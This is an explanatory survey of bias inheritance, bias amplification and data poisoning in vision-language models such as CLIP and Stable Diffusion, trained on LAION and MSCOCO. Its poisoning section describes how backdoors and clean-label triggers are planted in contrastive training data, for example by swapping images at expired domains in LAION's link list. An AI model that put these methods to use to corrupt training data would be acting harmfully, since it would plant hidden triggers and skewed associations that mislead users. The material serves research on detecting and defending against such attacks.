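# Data Poisoning and Bias Amplification in Vision-Language Models

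## How vision-language models learn from captioned images, and where they can be attacked

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that relate images to text. Some match pictures with captions, while others describe pictures in words or generate them from written prompts. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of images from the web, along with the text that accompanied them, and the models learn associations between the two. Many of these associations are harmless, such as snow with skis, but others are social. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, the trained model will tend to connect engineers with men. Researchers call this bias inheritance, and they use the term bias amplification when a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data. Attackers can exploit the same learning process through data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or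 altering data so that a system trained on it behaves as they want.

### Contrastive training

Much of the research concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption. This was slow because many different words can accompany the same picture. They made much more progress with the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

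CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of N image-text pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N caption vectors, and so an N × N table of similarities. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j. The probability that image i goes with caption j is then

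p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. (CLIP adjusts τ during training, starting from 0.07.) The loss for image i is −log p(i | i), which is small when the true caption gets a high probability. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and the loss for the batch is the average of the two.

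Suppose a batch holds three pairs, with these invented similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a nurse at a bedside" | "a surgeon at work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the nurse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the surgeon | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With τ set to 0.1 for easy arithmetic, the dog photo's scores become 3, 1 and 1, so its own caption gets a probability of 0.79 and its loss is 0.24. The nurse photo's own caption gets 0.67, for a loss of 0.41. The surgeon photo's own caption gets only 0.24, while the nurse caption gets 0.67, so the loss is 1.41. The average loss is 0.68 across the rows and 0.62 down the columns, and the loss for the batch is the mean of the two, 0.65. Giving all three captions equal probability would produce a loss of 1.10. The training software then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the loss, here mostly by moving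 the surgeon photo's vector towards "a surgeon at work" and away from "a nurse at a bedside". Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion pairings at each step.

The formula does not specify what makes someone a surgeon. If most surgeons in the data are men and most nurses are women, a man's face helps lower the loss, just as a surgical gown does. A learned link between a concept and something that merely tends to accompany it is called a spurious correlation. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these correlations to web captions, which often record what is present in a picture rather than what is important in it.

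After training, a user can classify images by writing one caption per class and choosing the most likely one for each image, or search a collection by ranking its images by similarity to a query. Other systems reuse the encoders. Assistants that answer questions about images, such as the open model LLaVA, connect a pretrained image encoder to a language model. To adapt these assistants to users, developers usually freeze the image encoder and train the connector or the language model on example instructions and answers, as Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Shadowcast*. This leaves the encoder's associations unchanged.

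Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, pass the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and then turn random noise into an image step by step, using the prompt's vectors to guide each step. The generator also trains on its own set of image-text pairs, so it can pick up skew from both the encoder and those pairs.

### Where the pairs come from

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues report that they searched public web sources for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, for a total of 400 million. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Researchers who study what such models learn from have therefore mostly used an open substitute, LAION-400M.

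Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image tag with alt-text, a short description that a page's author can add for readers who cannot see the image. They removed duplicates, alt-texts under five characters and images under five kilobytes. Then they scored the remaining pairs with CLIP and discarded those whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained. The successor, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which is about 12% of the 50 billion that *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports for the pool before similarity filtering.

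LAION's filter also removes good pairs that CLIP scores low. In the three-pair example, the surgeon photo and its caption score 0.20, so the filter would drop them even though the caption is accurate. Pairs that CLIP matches badly are therefore scarcer in the training data for later models. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points to the same dependence on CLIP in LAION-2B, a set of two billion pairs, and in the OpenCLIP models, which outside researchers trained as replications of CLIP.

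LAION-400M is also a list of links. The release includes web addresses, captions, metadata and CLIP embeddings, along with a tool that can download 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. Everyone who trains on the dataset has to download the images again, and some are no longer available by then. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy collected in September 2022 that recovered 90.7% of the pairs. A working link may also lead to a different image, because whoever controls the address can replace the original, which is why attackers are interested in expired domains. LAION filtered the pairs before publishing the list, so an image swapped in later goes unchecked unless the person downloading it scores the pairs again.

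To build MSCOCO, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, many from Flickr. They often searched for two things at once ("dog + car") to avoid tidy product-style shots. Eight paid crowd workers checked each image for 91 types of object, eight more marked every instance, and one traced each outline, which others then checked. Tracing alone took over 22 hours per thousand outlines, or about 55,000 hours for the 2.5 million objects. People also wrote the captions specifically to describe the pictures. For this reason, although LAION-400M has more than a thousand times as many images, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) warns against comparing the two collections by size.

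"Annotated" means different things for the two datasets. For MSCOCO, people looked at each picture and recorded what was in it. Nobody did this for LAION-400M, whose captions are by-products of web publishing. Labels for the people in its images came years later, from software. Girrbach and colleagues detected people automatically, had three multimodal models label a sample, and trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed. The labels record perceived gender and race, judged from appearance. Even human judges differ a good deal on race and ethnicity. Two human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.654 with each other and an average of 0.638 with the classifier, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

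MSCOCO also came without demographic labels, and its careful annotation evidently did not balance who appears in the photographs. Another team later had crowd workers label part of it for skin tone and perceived gender. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that the 8,692 labelled images with exactly one person show 5,216 lighter-skinned men, 2,536 lighter-skinned women, 714 darker-skinned men and 226 darker-skinned women.

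### Three things called bias

Those counts illustrate only one sense in which researchers use the word "bias". *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines *representation bias* as the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. If the target is half men and half women, a dataset with 80% men has a representation bias of 0.3, and the one-person images in MSCOCO, 68% of which show men, have a bias of 0.18. The number depends on the target, and choosing a target requires a judgement about what the data ought to look like.

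*Association bias* is the difference between how often a concept occurs among members of a group and how often it occurs among everyone else, again taking the largest difference over all groups and concepts. A dataset can have uneven representation without association bias, or the reverse. For example, if a dataset has 800 pictures of men and 200 of women, and 10% of each are engineers, it contains 80 male engineers and 20 female ones. Its association bias is zero because engineers are equally common among the men and the women, and the imbalance comes entirely from representation. A second dataset with 500 men and 500 women has the same number of male and female engineers if they make up 16% of the men and 4% of the women. Its representation is even, but its association bias is 0.12. The pictures captioned "engineer" are 80% men in both datasets, so looking only at them can't distinguish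 the two cases. Adding more pictures of women, with engineers as common among them as among the women already there, would fix the imbalance in the first dataset but wouldn't change the association in the second.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also define both quantities for a model, using its predicted probabilities instead of the data's frequencies, so that researchers can check whether the model reproduces a skew in the data or amplifies it.

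*Unequal error rates* are a separate complaint. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, set out the standard version, equal opportunity, for a system that makes yes-or-no predictions:

P(prediction = yes | truth = yes, group a) = P(prediction = yes | truth = yes, group b)

The corresponding test for image search is whether the correct photograph appears among the top results as often when it shows a woman as when it shows a man. A search engine could return equal numbers of men and women for every query and still fail this test if it returned the wrong photographs of women.

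### Points of attack and kinds of poisoning

An attacker can reach a vision-language system through its training data, the image database that a search system uses, or the input it receives during use. Sources differ on which of these attacks count as poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning in the training stage. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues also use the term for adding images to a search database without changing the model. The wider usage is convenient, but cleaning the training data does not protect against a poisoned database.

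*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) classifies training-data poisoning by its aim. *Indiscriminate* poisoning makes the model worse overall. *Targeted* poisoning makes it misread particular inputs chosen by the attacker, without affecting others. *Backdoor* poisoning makes the model give the attacker's answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise.

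Indiscriminate poisoning is noticeable because it lowers accuracy. Targeted poisoning and backdoors need not affect accuracy at all. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned CLIP-type models for *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), none of the models had significantly lower accuracy on the ordinary test, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the attack.

*Clean-label* poisoning restricts the attacker's method, and it can serve any of these aims. In CLIP's training data, the caption serves as the label. The crude way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to assorted images and replace their captions with ones naming the attacker's target. A person would see that these pairs do not match, and a similarity filter might well catch them too. In a clean-label attack, the image and caption appear to match. In a simple example from *CleanCLIP* (2023), the experimenters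 added the trigger patch to 1,500 training images whose true captions contained the word "banana" and left the captions unchanged. The captions were still true, but the model could learn to associate the patch with bananas, just as it might learn to associate a man's face with surgery. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than the crude kind, but assume a less powerful attacker.

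The attacks ask for quite different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Part of the training data, sometimes a large part |
| Targeted poisoning | Some training pairs; the attacker must also know in advance which input the model should misread |
| Backdoor poisoning | Some training pairs, and the later input, which has to contain the trigger |
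| Clean-label version of any of these | The training images, with captions that still fit them |
| Poisoning a search database | Some of the images in the collection |
| Altering the input | The one image or prompt in use |

The backdoor row has an exception that matters for bias. When the trigger is an ordinary word in a prompt, users will type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it the way they would a patch in an image.

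A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows, alongside their aim and access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. White-box assumptions usually overstate the attacker's knowledge, but less so in image search because, as Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues observe in *Poison once, fool many*, search systems often use publicly available models, which an attacker can also download. Qraitem and colleagues, who alter the input, assume only that the attacker can query a model. Some studies of backdoors in CLIP instead let the attacker change the training procedure itself. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) separates these from the case where the attacker can only contribute data. This distinction matters because attacks that control training are weak evidence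 of what someone who can only post pictures online could do. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) considers altering images generally more practical for such an attacker than altering text. This fits a list like LAION-400M, which fixes the captions but leaves the images on other people's servers.

### Unplanted, exploited and planted skew

Most of a model's associations between groups and concepts are skews that nobody planted. For example, no one set out to make darker-skinned women 2.6% of the one-person pictures in that part of MSCOCO. An attacker may also exploit an existing association. Qraitem and colleagues found that medical symbols push models towards classifying a person as "senior", presumably because the two often appear together on the web, and anyone can paste such a symbol onto a photograph of someone young. Finally, an attacker may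 plant a skew by feeding in training pairs that create it, or by adding images to a database so that a search for chief executives brings up men.

Developers cannot always tell from the data which of these has happened. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that without some assumption about the structure of the training data, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They then assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and built a detector on that assumption. If 80% of the engineers in a model's output are men, developers cannot tell from that figure alone whether someone planted the skew. They need evidence about where the images came from and who could have changed them, or an assumption like the one Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues made. The cause also determines what developers can do, since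 a planted skew has poisoned records to find and delete, while an attacker who exploits an existing skew may be relying entirely on genuine training pairs.

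## What audits of training data show about inherited bias

When a model associates engineers with men, its training data is a likely cause, but for years researchers could check only samples of that data. In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published labels for nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. They counted who appears in the dataset and which words appear with them, then tested whether those counts predict the biases of models trained on it.

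### Who appears in LAION

The team ran an object detector over the dataset and got 276.8 million boxes, each meant to enclose one person. They dropped boxes under 30 pixels on a side, because automatic gender labels don't reliably agree with human ones at that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One person checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, a box enclosed something other than a person, and in 7.5% the detector had missed someone.

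The team trained the classifiers on boxes that three multimodal models had given the same label. For gender, they picked 100,000 of these boxes from a sample of 3 million, with equal numbers for female, male, mixed and unclear. Mixed boxes were so rare that the team sometimes accepted a label from two of the three models. For race and ethnicity, they first searched the captions for words connected with each of seven groups, such as country names, then had the models label a million of the matching images per group.

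On boxes held back from training, the classifiers matched the agreed label 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race and ethnicity. These figures probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because boxes on which three models agree tend to be easy to classify. On two collections with human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

Two people also labelled 648 of the images. Neither they nor the classifier mistook men for women or the reverse, but they disagreed about people too hidden to judge, some of whom the classifier had assigned a gender because of their clothes. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the humans almost as well as they agreed with each other, which makes it about as good as a third annotator. But a third annotator would resolve little, because disagreement was high over who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The audit's largest racial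 skew concerns Middle Eastern people, so it depends on one of these disputed categories.

Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men therefore make up 55% of the boxes with a clear gender. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes have no race label, and White people appear in most of the boxes that do. Only 17% of the images show both men and women, so models train on many captions paired with images of only one gender.

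A smaller audit found the same majorities with different tools. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B. They could retrieve 46% of the images, which contained 79,902 usable faces. Two existing face classifiers both put White people at 50 to 60%, and both found more men than women. But one estimated 57 to 61% men and the other over 70%. The paper gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only the luck of the sample, and the choice of classifier clearly mattered far more. The classifiers even disagreed on whether Black women are over- or underrepresented. I would therefore

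 trust the direction of these skews more than the exact percentages.

In the same sample, women were overrepresented among younger faces and men among older ones. Angry faces were disproportionately male and happy faces disproportionately female. However, the classifier used to label emotions is only 66% accurate on its own benchmark and may have learned the same stereotype.

### Crime words in the captions

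Girrbach and colleagues also looked at which words accompany which people. They collected every image whose caption contains one of 63 crime-related words, set aside those with unclear or mixed labels, and compared each group's share with its usual share:

relative change = (share among crime captions − share overall) / share overall

If a group makes up 4% of the labelled images overall and 6% of those with crime captions, the relative change is (6 − 4) / 4, or +50%.

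The figure for men was +57%. Among racial and ethnic groups, it was highest for Middle Eastern people (+206%), followed by Black (+51%), Southeast Asian (+20%), Latino (+19%) and South Asian people (+13%). It was −22% for both White and East Asian people.

A change of +206% means that Middle Eastern people have about three times their usual share in the crime captions. That share could still be small, because a group that triples from 2% has only about 6%. Large groups have less room to grow. A group that starts with a 55% share can reach +82% at most, and +57% would take it to 86%. The men's figure is therefore more extreme than it looks beside the others.

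The search matches words regardless of their meaning in the caption. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", so a matching caption might refer to a victim or a lawyer, or advertise a phone's battery. The percentages therefore don't measure how often captions call someone a criminal, but they do show which words and faces occur together, and contrastive training uses those pairings.

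The tone of the captions shows a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women were negative. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial or ethnic group, at 40%.

### How well the data predict a model's skew

To test whether models inherit bias from their training data, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each occur at least 100 times in the dataset. They measured the data's bias in each category by taking the images that show only men or only women and calculating the share that show women.

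For CLIP, they measured how much closer a category's text vector lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

d(c) = (mean similarity to women's images − mean similarity to men's images) / standard deviation of all the similarities

If "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.20 with the women's pictures and 0.22 with the men's, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is −1. The team repeated the calculation with three sets of pictures and found correlations between data bias and model bias of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84. The highest was for pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though it was weaker for a second word list with more adjectives and other general terms.

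For Stable Diffusion, the team generated pictures of each category with versions 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 that showed exactly one person of clear gender. The share of women in these pictures had a correlation of 0.80 with the share in the data. The training data for both versions came from parts of LAION-5B, so the LAION-400M counts are a stand-in for it.

The paper summarises all this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage is R², the share of the variation between categories that a straight line accounts for. It was 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71 for the three sets of CLIP results, and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's bias that came from the data. These invented models show the difference:

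| Category | Women in the data | Model that doubles the skew | Model that halves it | Model that always shows fewer women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Chef | 40% | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Teacher | 60% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Nurse | 70% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

All three models have an R² of 1, because a straight line converts the data's percentages into the model's exactly. A high R² means that the data predict which categories lean towards women and how strongly, compared with other categories. Testing whether a model exaggerates these skews requires comparing their sizes in the data and in the model, as formal measures of amplification do. The test of CLIP doesn't allow this comparison, because one quantity is a percentage and the other is in standard deviations.

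Mislabelled pictures and words with several meanings would lower R², so they could account for some of the unexplained 30–40% of the variance. Girrbach and colleagues attribute it to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or to amplification by the models. But amplification doesn't necessarily lower R², since a model that doubled every skew would leave it unchanged.

The correlation does not prove that the data caused the bias, because nobody retrained a model on altered data to see what changed. Some of the bias in Stable Diffusion, for instance, could have come from its text encoder, which was taken from CLIP and brought associations from a different web collection that probably has similar skews. Still, inheritance is the most natural explanation when a model orders two thousand categories much as its training data does.

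The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few of the categories' captions accompany images of people who aren't White. The audit's largest skew, the +206%, was in race and ethnicity, so the audit could not show that this skew transfers to models.

### Whether more data helps

A larger dataset does not necessarily dilute these skews. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Hateful and similarly harmful text was nearly 12% more common in the larger set, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a fellow. The model trained on LAION-400M labelled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", compared with 41.3% for the model trained on LAION-2B-en.

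Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the test to 14 OpenCLIP models. They used portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts, who had stated their own race and gender. Each model had to match every portrait to one of eight captions. One caption described a human being, and the others named an animal, three species of ape, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person. For men, the models chose "criminal" this often:

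| Model | Black men, 400M pairs | Black men, 2B pairs | White men, 400M pairs | White men, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (151M parameters) | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-B-16 (150M) | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-L-14 (428M) | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

The abstract reports that the probability for Black men rose by "65%" in the largest model, which means 65 percentage points, a sixfold increase. More data lowered the rates in the two smaller models.

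Lower rates did not always mean a smaller gap between groups, however. With the smaller dataset, ViT-B-32 labelled nearly every man a criminal, so the rates for Black and White men were only 10 points apart. With the larger dataset, the rate for White men fell much further than the rate for Black men, and the gap grew to 46 points. In ViT-L-14, the gap grew from 4 points to 16, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 1.5 to 1.3. Whether more data made a model worse therefore depends on whether the measure is the rate, the gap or the ratio.

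The test also includes only one harmless caption, "human being", so a model that gives it a low score is left with seven offensive ones. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, wording or architectures could easily reverse the results. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) also tested a ViT-L-14 trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs, but with different portraits and captions. In one of their two image collections, the model labelled only 3% of faces as criminal.

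Al Sahili and colleagues measured skew as the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8, or 0.5. When the training data grew from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs, 14 of the 24 skew values rose and 10 fell, across two model sizes, two image collections and six kinds of skew. These results are much more mixed than their conclusion that the larger dataset increased bias on every measure. The best support for that conclusion is the racial skew in crime labels, which rose in the larger model on both collections, from 2.76 to 4.02 and from 2.18 to 4.64. But when only 3% of faces get a label, the result depends on a few dozen pictures per group.

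The paper also contradicts itself about how the data source affects gender bias. Its abstract says using LAION instead of OpenAI's private collection improves gender fairness, but its results section says the LAION models are systematically more gender-biased.

Even a clear result from comparing LAION releases would not isolate the effect of dataset size. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION lowered its similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger release, so the filtering changed along with the number of pairs.

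Surveys of many more models also appear to disagree. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on pictures that go against a usual pattern. One test was to recognise hair colour, including that of blond men, who are rare in the celebrity photographs used. The other was to recognise types of car, including country cars pasted into city scenes. Each model was scored on its accuracy for the group it handled worst. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars.

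Curation seemed to help as well. On the car test, models trained on a curated set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to curation alone, which goes too far because the two averages cover different models. However, curated data also gave higher scores in their comparisons of models with the same architecture.

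*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that, across 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets, models trained on data that had been filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to show more social bias. The study measured bias with embedding association tests, which check, for instance, whether a model places pictures of one group closer to pleasant words than pictures of another.

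The two findings can both be true. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether a model gets hair and cars right when the surroundings mislead it, whereas association tests measure stereotypes. A model trained only on images with well-matched captions could learn to separate hair colour from gender and still absorb stereotypes, because many stereotypical images may be accurately captioned. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this reading in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more its biased impressions of faces resemble those of humans. More data may let a model fit everything in its data more closely, including the stereotypes.

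### Whether larger models help

The evidence that larger models are less biased is weaker still. In the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but only 0.48 with scores on the hair test and 0.05, effectively zero, with scores on the car test. When they compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on hair and 4.2 lower on cars. The car score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13.

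Al Sahili and colleagues found that the effect of model size on bias depends on the training data. In OpenAI's CLIP, the larger model had much less gender skew in its crime labels than the smaller one (0.23 versus 1.19 on one collection, and 0.20 versus 1.09 on the other). In the LAION models, this skew rose with size in three of four comparisons.

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, 2025) describes a test on more than 70,000 videos of people who had given their own age and gender. The models ranked about a thousand labels for each person, and a result counted as harmful if most of the top five were harmful labels, such as "pig" or "cockroach". Results were harmful for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. For BLIP2, which outperforms CLIP on standard vision tasks, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

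Hazirbas counts BLIP2 as more unequal than CLIP because its ratio between the two groups is nearly 7 to 1. But BLIP2 gave harmful labels to both groups less often than CLIP did, and its gap in percentage points was smaller. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to women more often than to men (57.5% versus 27.5%), while BLIP2 gave them to men more often than to women (45.7% versus 33.6%). Larger versions of CLIP assigned harmful labels with higher confidence.

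### From bias inside a model to bias in use

Some applications use models like CLIP without further training. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a ViT-L-14 model trained on LAION-2B by having it choose among 42 occupations for each of 25,416 photographs. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. It recognised 13.4% of the women and 37.2% of the men as doctors. Its answers differed significantly by gender in 19 occupations and by age in seven.

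The team then looked for the source of the gender bias among the image encoder's 384 attention heads, components that each contribute part of the final vector. They picked four heads that seemed to carry gender information and replaced each one's output with its average over all the images. This lowered their measure of bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly raised accuracy. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not match these results. Most of the bias remained, so the four heads explain only a little of it.

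Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether bias in a model's vectors predicts bias in its search results. For each photograph of, say, a Black woman, they measured whether its vector was closer to those of 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words from a list of about 20,000, and averaged how positive people consider those words. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses, which covered three models and six groups.

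This link is less surprising than it sounds, because both measurements come from the same vectors. A photograph whose vector lies close to those of negative words will retrieve negative words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't trivial, since they found it weaker for underrepresented groups. They also found it stronger in larger models.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the link largely disappeared in systems that put a language model after the image encoder. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and trained a small connector from each to the same language model, leaving the CLIP models and the language model unchanged. They compared the bias of each CLIP model with the bias of the finished system when it captioned images or answered questions about them. None of the 28 correlations was statistically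 significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Ramos and colleagues also offer another explanation for not finding one. Fitting every encoder to the same language model seems to have removed most of the differences between them. The average similarity between the models' vector spaces rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 at the connector's output after training.

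The CLIP scores also varied with the images tested. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole image collection had the highest bias on the collection's pictures of guitars. Anyone choosing an encoder for an assistant would therefore do better to test the finished assistant than to rely on the encoder's score.

The finished systems may still have inherited bias despite this result. The correlations only test whether more biased encoders produce more biased systems. If all ten systems had inherited the same strong skew, there would be no differences between them to predict, and the correlations would still be near zero.

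## Whether models exaggerate the skew in their data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported that image-recognition models' predictions exaggerated the gender skews in their training data. Later work has weakened that finding considerably, partly by measuring exaggeration differently and partly, for text-to-image models, by changing which training pictures count as the fair comparison.

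### The first measure

The best-known example is cooking. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and with who or what takes part in it. In the training set, 33% of the people cooking were men, so about 67% were women. When the model labelled new photographs, it identified 16% of the people cooking as men and 84% as women, a rise of 17 percentage points for women. The paper's abstract gives the same change as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%. Those figures are the gaps between the women's and men's shares, but they are easily mistaken for the women's share.

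The calculation starts with a bias score for each activity or object o and each group g:

b(o, g) = (number of images with o and g) / (number of images with o and any of the groups)

Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data. Zhao and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the group has more than an equal share of the training images (more than half, with two groups), and averaged over all activities or objects:

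mean amplification = (1 / number of activities) × Σ [b_model(o, g) − b_data(o, g)]

The mean amplification was 5.0 percentage points for 212 activities in imSitu and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in MSCOCO, so cooking was an unusually strong case. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, and the skews that were already strong tended to grow most. In activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the people, the skew grew by 7.2 points on average.

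Both models had to give a single answer for each photograph, and this alone can exaggerate a skew. Suppose a model can see the cook's gender in half of the photographs, but in the other half the face is hidden and the only clue is that someone is cooking. If 67% of the cooks in each half are women, the best guess for every hidden face is "woman". The model then labels 67% of the first half and 100% of the second half as women, or 83.5% overall. The half-and-half split is invented, so the closeness to the real 84% isn't evidence that the models worked this way, but the example shows that a model can amplify a skew while making the most accurate guess available every time.

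### Separating two directions of error

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure, one of which is that it ignores how common each group is in the dataset. For example, a dataset might contain 90 men, 30 of them cooking, and 30 women, 20 of them cooking. (The counts are from the paper, which doesn't name the groups or the task.) Men make up 60% of the cooks, so cooking counts as skewed towards men, although women are twice as likely to be cooking. A model that labelled every woman as cooking and no man as cooking would exaggerate the link between women and cooking, but its score would be −0.6, which counts as a large reduction in bias.

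In MSCOCO, similarly, men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens but make up 71% of the dataset, so ovens are associated with women. The model strengthened this association, but the measure recorded the change as a 10-point improvement.

The measure also leaves out groups with less than an equal share. With three groups, a model can exaggerate the links for two and still score zero if it leaves the third unchanged. Finally, the measure combines two kinds of mistake. Men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model might have added keyboards to pictures of men or labelled women at keyboards as men.

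Wang and Russakovsky's replacement first checks whether group a and task t occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, whether P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t). If so, y = 1, and otherwise y = 0. There are then two versions of the change Δ:

group → task: Δ = P(model predicts t | image shows a) − P(t | a)

task → group: Δ = P(model predicts a | image shows t) − P(a | t)

BiasAmp = average over all pairs of [y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ]

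Comparing with chance corrects for unequal group sizes. Subtracting Δ when y = 0 includes links that are weaker than chance, so making a rare combination rarer now counts as amplification. Conditioning on what the image actually shows separates the two directions. The cooking model that scored −0.6 now has a group-to-task score of +0.33.

For keyboards, the new measure shows that the model exaggerated the skew when it labelled gender, not when it predicted keyboards. In pictures with keyboards, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. In pictures of men, it predicted keyboards less often than they occurred (0.20% versus 0.32%).

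This was true of much of the original result. The MSCOCO model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when only 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky changed only the score at which the model labels someone a man, so that the overall share was correct. On the test images, the average amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' much more elaborate correction, which adjusts the predictions jointly to keep each object's gender ratio close to the training ratio, reduced it only to 0.021.

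An average near zero can hide pairs that move in opposite directions. Some amplification also remained in a model that Wang and Russakovsky trained themselves with thresholds set this way. Its task-to-group score was 0.027, with a 95% margin of 0.013, while its group-to-task score was indistinguishable from zero. When they masked the people in the pictures, the task-to-group score rose to 0.049, because the model could rely only on the surrounding objects. They suggest that many systems don't need to predict gender at all, and a captioner that writes "person" can't amplify bias from task to group.

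### What makes a model amplify more

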